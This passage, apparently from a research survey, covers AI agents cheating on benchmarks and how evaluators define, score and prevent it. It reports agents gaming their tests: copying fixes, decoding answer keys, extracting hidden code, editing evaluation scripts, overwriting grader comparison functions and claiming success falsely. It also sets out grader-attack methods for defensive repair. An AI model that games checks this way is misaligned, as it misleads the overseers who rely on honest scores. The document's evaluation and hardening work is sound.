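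Agents given Dreadnode's severe instruction may have avoided the prohibited actions because they expected to be caught, since the instruction included a warning of monitoring and automatic failure as well as a list of those actions. The standard instruction contained no threat and still cut attempts from 33.0% to 18.6%, so the expectation of being caught is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Giving agents the severe instruction's list with and without the warning would show how much of the remaining reduction depends on the warning.

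## How to count runs that cheated

Evaluators disagree about what to do with a run's score when the transcript shows cheating, partly because they disagree about what counts as cheating.

### Three views of a looked-up fix

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in an open-source project. It has internet access, and its instructions don't mention searching for solutions. It finds the maintainers' fix on GitHub, copies it and passes.

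CAISI would call this cheating. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" in a way that undermines the measurement, whatever the instructions said. The case for it is that people use the score to predict how an agent will handle new faults, and in real work, as CAISI points out, an agent can't look ahead to see how someone else solved the same problem. Evaluators also don't have to guess what the model understood. The drawback is that an agent can obey every instruction and still be counted as cheating because it went against an unwritten intention.

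Under AISI's definition, an agent cheats when it tries to reach a goal by a shortcut the task should not permit, using an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly disallow. The label doesn't necessarily imply intent to deceive. AISI would probably not count the lookup as cheating unless the task's scope confined the agent to the supplied code. Agents can know this standard in advance, and it identifies conduct that matters outside the test. A company that hires an agent to attack one server needs to know whether it will attack another, even unsuccessfully. But a rule-based definition can miss runs that spoil the measurement. Shao and colleagues note that ordinary searching or file access can spoil it while fully complying with the rules.

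Some engineers see nothing wrong with the lookup unless the instructions forbid it. Programmers routinely check whether a later release has fixed a fault, and most clients would prefer the maintainers' tested fix to a new one. Jain accepts that broad access may be part of the task when an evaluation is meant to test how agents use a project's surroundings. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, explicitly allows agents to reuse public methods and code. But SWE-bench contains only faults that someone has already fixed, so looking up the answer can work on every task there, and much less often in ordinary work.

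The table applies each view to variations on the example.

| What the agent does | CAISI | AISI | Allowed unless forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the fix; no rule or scope limit prevents it | Cheating | Not cheating | Not cheating |
| Copies the fix despite a rule against it | Cheating | Cheating | Cheating |
| Breaks the rule by searching, but finds nothing and fails | Unsuccessful attempt | Attempted cheating | Rule-breaking |
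| Copies the fix in a test of how well agents find existing fixes | Not cheating | Not cheating | Not cheating |

Evaluators can resolve much of the dispute by asking separately whether a pass is evidence of the ability under test and whether the agent broke a rule. CAISI's definition suits the first question and AISI's suits the second. In the example, the agent should get no credit for repairing the fault, but it has not broken a rule.

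Anthropic drew a similar distinction when Claude Opus 4.6 decoded BrowseComp's answer key. According to The Decoder, the company did not consider this an alignment failure but lowered the model's BrowseComp scores after finding that it had obtained answers in unintended ways. Terminal-Bench's maintainers call it reward hacking when an agent finds a solution online, and reserve "cheating" for misconduct by submitters.

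Clear rules also help, since copying a fix that the instructions forbid is wrong under all three views. CAISI found that its prompts had been inconsistent. On Cybench, it had not told agents to avoid published walkthroughs. On CVE-Bench, it had banned looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. It now recommends that evaluators state every rule they will enforce, and no others.

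### One model, 11 hours or 270

The choice of counting rule had an extreme effect in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR summarises a model's results as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a human would need, not how long the agent runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

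METR's definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheated attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
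|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | — |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

The estimates differ so much because the suite has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model seems to succeed on most of the long tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than anything in the suite, and METR has to extrapolate. Dropping the cheated attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks.

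How cheated attempts are counted also determines how the model ranks. Under METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. That is behind Claude Mythos Preview, which had scored at least 16 hours, but GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of it if cheated attempts count as successes. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

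### Pass, fail, drop or rerun

The bias of each rule is easier to see in a simple pass rate. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes 40 without cheating, passes 20 by cheating and fails 40. If it could have solved five of the 20 without cheating and none of the 40 it failed, its true ability is 45%.

| Treatment of the 20 cheated passes | Calculation | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 60 of 100 | 60% | 15 points too high |
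| Count as failures | 40 of 100 | 40% | 5 points too low |
| Drop | 40 of 80 | 50% | 5 points too high |
| Rerun with the shortcut closed | 45 of 100 | 45% | None, apart from chance |

Counting cheated runs as passes overstates how many tasks the agent can solve, unless it could have solved every task on which it cheated.

Counting runs that cheated as failures has the opposite bias, since it assumes the agent could not have solved any of those tasks without cheating. This is a sensible rule for a leaderboard, because it removes any gain from cheating. It is less cautious in a test for dangerous abilities, where underestimating the model is the more serious mistake.

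Dropping the runs that cheated can bias the score in either direction. The score is accurate only if the agent would have done as well on the dropped tasks as it did on the rest. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the dropped tasks are the hard ones and the score is too high. Luo and colleagues report some evidence of this. In their SWE-Bench Pro comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. Dropping runs also leaves each model with a different set of tasks, which makes comparisons unfair. Dropping failed attempts to cheat as well raises the score further.

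A rerun replaces these assumptions with a measurement, but it costs more. Like Cursor's experiment, it also depends on closing every shortcut without removing legitimate help. The agent should get only one new attempt per task, because more attempts would give it extra chances to pass by luck.

Cursor's figures for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro show how much the choice of rule can change a score. The model scores 87% if passes with a retrieved fix count as passes, about 32% if they count as failures, and about 71% if they are dropped. The last figure is close to the 73% that the model scored when Cursor reran the whole benchmark with the routes to those fixes closed. Dropping worked well there because the model could solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had copied. It didn't work on METR's long tasks because too little data was left from runs without cheating.

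CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. The choice hardly matters when cheating is rare. If an agent passes 400 of 1,000 tasks legitimately and three by cheating, its score is 40.0% if we count the three as failures and 40.1% if we discard them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports two ways of scoring cheated runs on BrowseComp. After improving its detection of cheating, Anthropic found three more unintended solutions in the model's best single-agent run. It marked them incorrect without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent version, it found 11, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 incorrect would have lowered it by about 0.9 points instead of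 0.24. The difference is small but larger than some gaps between adjacent models on a leaderboard.

### Scoring the procedure as well as the result

An agent can also reach the right result improperly without trying to game the test. For example, it might send a patient's records to a clinic before the patient consents. Some researchers therefore score how the agent worked as well as what it achieved.

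In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, four times per task. They then had GPT-5 judge each conversation, and counted a success only if the agent passed six checks: it followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of τ-bench's reported successes failed at least one check.

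This range covers more than breaches of procedural integrity, although later papers cite it as the share of successes that hid such breaches. The last two checks concern the quality of service, and three of the others concern what the agent told the customer. In the airline tasks, actions that broke the policy made up between 24% and 35% of the violations, depending on the model.

The stricter scoring changed the ranking in retail. Mistral-Large-3 scored 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61% on the ordinary score, but when every check had to pass, Mistral-Large-3 fell to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking to 27%. GPT-5 fell from 79% to 58% and stayed first, though it was also the judge and might have favoured its own style of answer. The researchers reviewed all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94 to 95% of the flags, so false alarms were uncommon. Because they reviewed only flagged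 runs, they could not find violations that the judge had missed.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) builds its rules into the environment instead of using a language-model judge. In its 47 simulated cases, which are based on real ones, an agent must help a patient get care from insurers, clinics and suppliers. Whenever the agent acts, the software checks whether it has permission, whether it has evidence for the facts it uses and whether the case prohibits the action. Fourteen models reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). The most common violation was acting without permission, which occurred in 164 runs.

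Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%. With the procedural rules enforced, both scored 52.5%. A hospital comparing them on outcomes alone would find Claude Opus 5 clearly better, even though they tie on the stricter score. The fixed checks are repeatable, but they leave out another 134 rules of conduct that require judgement.

The share of flawed successes also depends on how trivial a violation can be and still count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-score runs (83%) by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, on τ²-bench. One frequent violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbids but which may not affect the customer. Under a single pass-or-fail verdict, this counts the same as an unauthorised refund.

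*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original score unchanged and reports four checks beside it. The checks test whether the grader gives the same result again, whether the answer came from traceable work, whether the agent's claim of success was true and whether the result is stable over five runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, met all four checks. The other 65 were not all cheats, because a pass also fails the checks if the grader can't run offline or if the agent's results vary too much between runs. On Terminal-Bench, where 42.2% of 180 passes met all four checks, unstable results were the main cause of failure.

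### What a report should disclose

Readers can apply their own counting rule if a report gives the total number of runs (N), the honest passes (H) and the cheated passes (C):

- cheated runs as passes: (H + C) / N
- cheated runs as failures: H / N
- cheated runs dropped: H / (N − C)

The third score always lies between the other two, so the highest and lowest scores differ by C / N, the share of all runs that passed by cheating. Differences between time horizon estimates have no such limit, which is a good reason to publish results for each task, or at least the estimate under each rule, as METR did.

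The report should also give the number of failed attempts to cheat, which don't affect the first two scores but show how the agent behaves. It should calculate the cheating rate over all runs, because a rate among passes can be misleading. If a model stops cheating on a task it can't solve, it fails the task, and the rate falls partly because that run is no longer counted. Luo and colleagues estimate that this accounted for about seven points of the fall from 73% to 11% between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *RSI-Master* (2026), a study of agents that run experiments to improve AI models, excludes hacked submissions from its accepted results but keeps them in the denominator of its hacking rate.

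A count of cheating runs means little unless readers know how cheating was defined. A report should therefore include the exact rules given to the agent, the agent's access to the internet and project history, and how the evaluator reviewed transcripts. It should also list any tasks the evaluator reran and what changed. CAISI recommends publishing the transcripts, or a representative subset if some tasks must stay private.

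Borderline decisions deserve the same treatment. The audit data released with *OWE-Bench* list every deliberate exploit attempt found in the audited leaderboard runs, along with 11 borderline cases that the researchers did not count. In one kind, the agent used an edited copy of a checker to take measurements during development. Readers who would have counted the borderline cases can add them to the total.

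Evaluators should also disclose who could influence the report. METR says that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that their review did not change the post's conclusions or tone.

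## Remedies for each class of flaw, and whether they hold

Removing ways to cheat from a benchmark leaves evaluators with fewer disputed runs. Each class of flaw has its own remedy, and most are simple to describe. However, researchers have begun attacking repaired benchmarks again, and many of the repairs have failed.

### Keeping answers out of reach

The harness needs the reference solution only for grading, so it can keep the solution on another machine until the agent has stopped. For tasks taken from a project's history, the maintainers should delete the later commits, along with the branches and tags that lead to them, and keep the earlier history. Searching the finished container for distinctive lines of the fix would catch copies left in build folders.

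Hiding the answer file doesn't help if the answers are online. Wang and colleagues point out that NetArena's public code repository contains 5,000 of its questions with their answers. An agent with open internet access could look them up.

CAISI set its network rules after studying what its agents had used the internet for. Most often, the agents installed software packages. In hacking challenges, they also read documentation and consulted FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers that helps with some cryptography problems. CAISI decided to run coding evaluations fully offline. In cyber evaluations, it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

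A list of approved sites is safer than a list of blocked ones, because someone can always upload another copy of the answers. Package registries can still expose a later release of the project under repair, but a copy of the registry frozen at the task's start date would prevent this.

### Grading in a clean environment

To protect the grader, the harness should stop the agent, copy out only the files the task asks for, and grade them in a new environment with its own tests and programs. Terminal-Bench adopted this design in version 3.0. The files it copies include database snapshots, compiled programs and whole virtual-machine images, so the method can work even when the task is to set up a running system.

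The grader must also treat everything it receives as untrusted data. It should read replies with a parser that can't execute them and reject anything in the wrong format. If it has to run submitted code, it should run it in a separate process that can't write the score. A fresh container alone is not enough, because the code can still forge the test log, as it can in SWE-bench.

Some benchmarks can't completely separate the agent from the grader. For these, Wang and colleagues recommend using operating system permissions to control what the agent can read and write, and checking that the scoring scripts are unchanged before running them.

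### Each defence closes one route

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) shows why a benchmark needs to protect its answers and its grader separately. Agents had to improve a machine-learning model on one of three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images or judging the sentiment of sentences. They could inflate the reported score by editing the evaluation code or reading the test data during training. The researchers compared four sets of rules, which they call trust regimes. The table shows how often scripted attacks succeeded in 120 runs per regime with each of two language models.

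| Trust regime | Editing the evaluation code | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Score computed with a clean copy of the code | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

The researchers also ran agents that had only been told to improve the score. These agents edited the evaluation code in half of their runs and never tried to read the test data. The 50% is weak evidence about how often agents cheat, because any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt. The rate could also mean that one of the two agent designs always edited the script and the other never did. Both language models were small and old by current standards.

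With both protections on, runs in which the agent changed nothing took about 2% longer. When agents worked on the task, using a clean copy of the evaluation code raised the median running time by 25 to 31%, while blocking access to the test data added a few percent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to extra evaluations and trusted checks. Their file monitor can miss reads made by other programs that the agent starts, so a benchmark should enforce the block through the operating system.

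*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also found that defences work better together. Stricter boundaries around the evaluation cut exploits by 41.5%, and restricting file access cut them by 36.9%. All the measures together cut the exploit rate by 87.7%, from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%), so the protections did not noticeably hinder legitimate work.

### Testing for passes without work

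Before release, developers should run an agent that does nothing on every task and investigate any score above zero. They should also run one that answers at random, because an agent can pass half of a set of yes-or-no questions by guessing. A third useful test agent gives every question the same long list of common answers. Wang and colleagues describe such a list for WebArena, containing small numbers and words such as "yes" and "no", which the text check accepts on many tasks.

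These runs can also expose errors in how the harness handles missing results. MLE-bench's grader catches any error during scoring and returns no score. According to Wang and colleagues, the later code does not treat the missing score as a failure. A malformed submission can therefore go unrecorded as a failure. The harness should give zero when a score is missing and keep crashed tasks in the total, since dropping them raises the pass rate.

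The lasting fix is to require evidence that an idle agent can't produce, such as the relevant lookup and the correct reason for a refusal in τ-bench. The developers then need to rerun the idle agent, because the new check may also pass by default.

### Testing the checks themselves

Developers should test the grader itself by confirming that it accepts a reference solution and rejects deliberately wrong ones. Dong and colleagues say that a grader should check exactly what the task states, including any required method.

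Testing a repaired grader against one reference solution is not enough to show that it still accepts honest solutions. When Zhong and colleagues repaired KernelBench automatically, they confirmed after each change to the grader that the reference solution still passed. The final grader stopped every attack in their test, but it also rejected every honest solution because it blocked a standard function for compiling custom graphics code. The task's instructions demonstrate this function, but the reference solution never uses it. After the researchers relaxed two of the new defences, all the attacks still failed, and honest solutions passed 98% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7.

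Even several stored solutions may not be enough to test a repair. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, one proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions to a task but rejected a correct new one, because the harness no longer copied a file that the new solution needed. A fresh attempt by an honest agent exposed the error before the repair took effect.

For code, the tests should vary the size, type and memory layout of the inputs as well as their values, and the output must depend on the inputs. CAISI also suggests hidden tests with different values from those the agent can see, which would catch a program that stores the expected results.

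Website tasks need frozen copies of the sites to avoid the breakdowns that affected OSWorld. Dong and colleagues also recommend fixing the versions of the operating system and applications, and replaying a sample of tasks before release to confirm that agents can still complete them. Some checks are impossible in the task's environment. Zhong and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task that requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so a better test can't fix the task unless the environment changes too.

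### What the two checklists catch

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions for a valid score into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items: 10 on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. Which outcome items apply depends on the grading method, so a benchmark that uses unit tests can skip the items on text matching. Wang and colleagues' Agent-Eval Checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions and focuses on security.

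| Problem | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Agent-Eval Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed answers | Isolation from the ground truth; data left over from earlier tasks | Answers in the agent's files; unnecessary internet access |
| Exposed grader | A general item on exploitable bugs; judges that agents can manipulate | Shared environments; executed replies; unprotected judges; excessive permissions |
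| Passes without work | Guessable answers; replies that list every option; trivial goal states | A do-nothing run on every task; checks that the code defines but never calls |
| Inaccurate checks | Test quality and coverage; varied inputs; equivalent answers; unstable tests | Loose text matching; number formats; scorers never tested on misleading input |
| Broken tasks | Service outages; changing websites; unsolvable set-ups | Little |
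| Reporting | Known flaws and their effect; statistical uncertainty; baselines | Little |

The Agent-Eval Checklist is more useful for finding ways to attack a benchmark. Its questions about shared environments and output that the agent can alter would lead a reviewer directly to the weaknesses in Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is more useful for finding reasons a benchmark would fail correct work, such as OSWorld's dependence on live websites, which is not a security flaw.

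When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. Both lists depend on how thoroughly the reviewer investigates. The 2025 audit gave four benchmarks full marks for isolation, but later attacks got around it in all four, so a working test of a checklist item is more convincing than a reviewer's judgment that the benchmark satisfies it.

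### Transcript review as a backstop

Reading transcripts can catch agents that cheat by exploiting unrepaired flaws. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three language models each receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The list includes examples of what to count and what to ignore, and an "other" category for new methods. The models rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and cite the relevant messages, and the system reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

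Evaluators can build such a system on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts from the UK's AISI and Meridian Labs, which CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) supplies example scanners for it, including one that finds commands missing from the agent's environment, which can be a sign of a broken task as well as a struggling agent.

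Mohl and colleagues recommend transcript analysis for several items on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, such as whether the agent accessed the ground truth and whether the grader accepts a reply that lists every possible answer. Transcripts can prove that a problem exists but not that a benchmark is safe, because a later model may find a flaw that earlier models missed.

Review is also too inaccurate to correct scores without human checking. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, but ten of those passes had an exposed answer, so its honest score is 50%. Mohl and colleagues measured two detection settings. The broader one caught 75% of cases and flagged 20% of clean transcripts, so automatically failing every flagged pass would lower the agent's score to about 43%. The stricter one caught 39% of cases and flagged 4% of clean transcripts, which would leave the score at about 54%.

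For this reason, a leaderboard that uses automatic review needs an appeals process. Terminal-Bench lets submitters challenge its judge's findings and promised to release the judge so that they could check their runs before submitting. CAISI found that clearer task rules also reduced false alarms, presumably because reviewers no longer had to guess what the evaluator meant to forbid.

### Attacking repaired benchmarks again

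Wang and colleagues tested whether BenchJack's findings could be used to repair the ten benchmarks it had attacked. For each benchmark, they gave a coding agent the working exploit and the list of flaws and had it patch the benchmark. They then reran the original exploit, followed by a new BenchJack audit that could look for a different attack.

The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but the new audits often found new ones. The hack rate, the share of tasks an exploit passes, fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among those that remained highly vulnerable. Rerunning only the original exploits would have suggested that nearly every repair had worked.

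Work continued on the four more successful cases: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of patching and attacking, all four had hack rates below 10%, and the rates for WebArena and OSWorld had fallen to zero.

These figures are encouraging, but the four benchmarks were selected because their first patches had worked relatively well. AgentBench started at only 33%, so its improvement was smaller than the paper's phrase "from near 100% to under 10%" implies. A hack rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no working attack in that round. It doesn't show that correct work still passes, since a grader that rejected everything would also have a hack rate of zero.

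### Why a shared environment resists patching

When the agent and grader share an environment, the grader may depend on test files, settings, libraries, system programs, a clock and a score file, all of which the agent can change. The defender has to protect all of these, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. A patch usually protects only the one the last attack used. Any check the patch adds also runs in the environment the agent has prepared, so the agent may be able to change it too. Wang and colleagues conclude that such flaws are "design choices to be undone".

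*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* tested separation and patching both individually and together. The researchers first moved grading into a separate sandbox that receives only specified files. One language model then attacked the grader with its code in view, and another agent repaired each weakness found, for up to 15 rounds. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model. The stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with these success rates per attempt:

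| Version of the benchmark | Attacks without hints | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks with the grader's code visible | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Patched only | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Separated only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Separated and patched | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation did far more than patching to stop published exploits, many of which tamper with programs or files that the grader uses. Neither remedy did much alone against an attacker who could read the grader's code. With both in place, such an attacker still succeeded in 72.9% of attempts after five rounds and 63.1% after 15. The rate was still falling slowly when the researchers stopped.

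One task, to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why attacks continue after separation. At first, the harness copied the whole project folder to the grading sandbox, including tests the agent could have changed. The repair agent limited the transfer to the file being fixed and added its own tests. The attacker then used code in that file to disable a comparison function the tests relied on. When the repair agent wrote a replacement function, the attacker overwrote that too. Later attacks skipped tests or ended the program early, until the repaired grader compared the results independently and required every test to finish. Claude Opus 5 failed all three attempts on the final version.

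Repeated attacks were essential to that result. For comparison, the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task and then made a single repair. On the Astropy task, that repair left the comparison function exposed, and all three of Claude Opus 5's attacks succeeded.

Repairs can also make a grader too strict. In the earlier work by Zhong and colleagues, which did not move grading to a separate sandbox, patching cut the success rate of published attacks on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks from 50% to 39%, but the pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. The later system reviewed each patch, replayed stored solutions and had an agent solve the task from scratch. Without those three checks, the honest pass rate on the 102 tasks would have been 71.2% instead of 91.2%.

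The checks did not prevent all the damage. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Maintainers should therefore publish the honest pass rate before and after a repair, along with the attack rate.

### What the remedies cost

Restricting internet access makes a test less realistic, because programmers and security researchers look things up. Terminal-Bench 3.0 gives agents internet access for this reason but tells them not to look for solutions to its tasks. Its maintainers call the instruction "surprisingly effective", but the Dreadnode experiment suggests that some models will ignore it. A benchmark that allows internet access therefore depends more on reviewing transcripts and removing tasks whose solutions appear online.

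Tasks that require current information need the live web, since a frozen copy can only partly test an agent's ability to find it. Dong and colleagues suggest recording the dates of such tasks and their answers, and logging every source the agent retrieves. Reviewers can use the log to see whether the agent found the evidence or a published answer key, but only after the run.

Repairs also make old and new scores incomparable. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1, and most of the agents it retested scored higher. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. A reader who compared its new score with another agent's old one could mistake the effect of the repair for a difference in ability.

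Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show what should happen to old results. A change to the first number means agents must run the tasks again, because the tasks or the environment have changed. A change to the second means the old results must be regraded, and a change to the third leaves the old scores valid. Regrading is much cheaper than rerunning, but it can't correct for exposed answers. If an agent copied a solution during the original run, its stored files will still pass the new grader.

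Publishing a benchmark's code helps attackers as well as auditors. On the separated and patched Terminal-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded about five times as often when it could read the grader's code. But Zhu and colleagues and the BenchJack team read public code to find many of the flaws they reported. Keeping the code secret would have hidden those flaws from outsiders without removing them. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist calls for developers to publish both the data and the harness while taking steps against contamination.

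Developers can publish the harness and some example tasks but keep the scored tasks and their solutions private. CAISI suggests giving the solutions to reviewers on request. Outsiders could then audit the harness, which affects every task, but would have to rely on the developer to find errors in the private tests.
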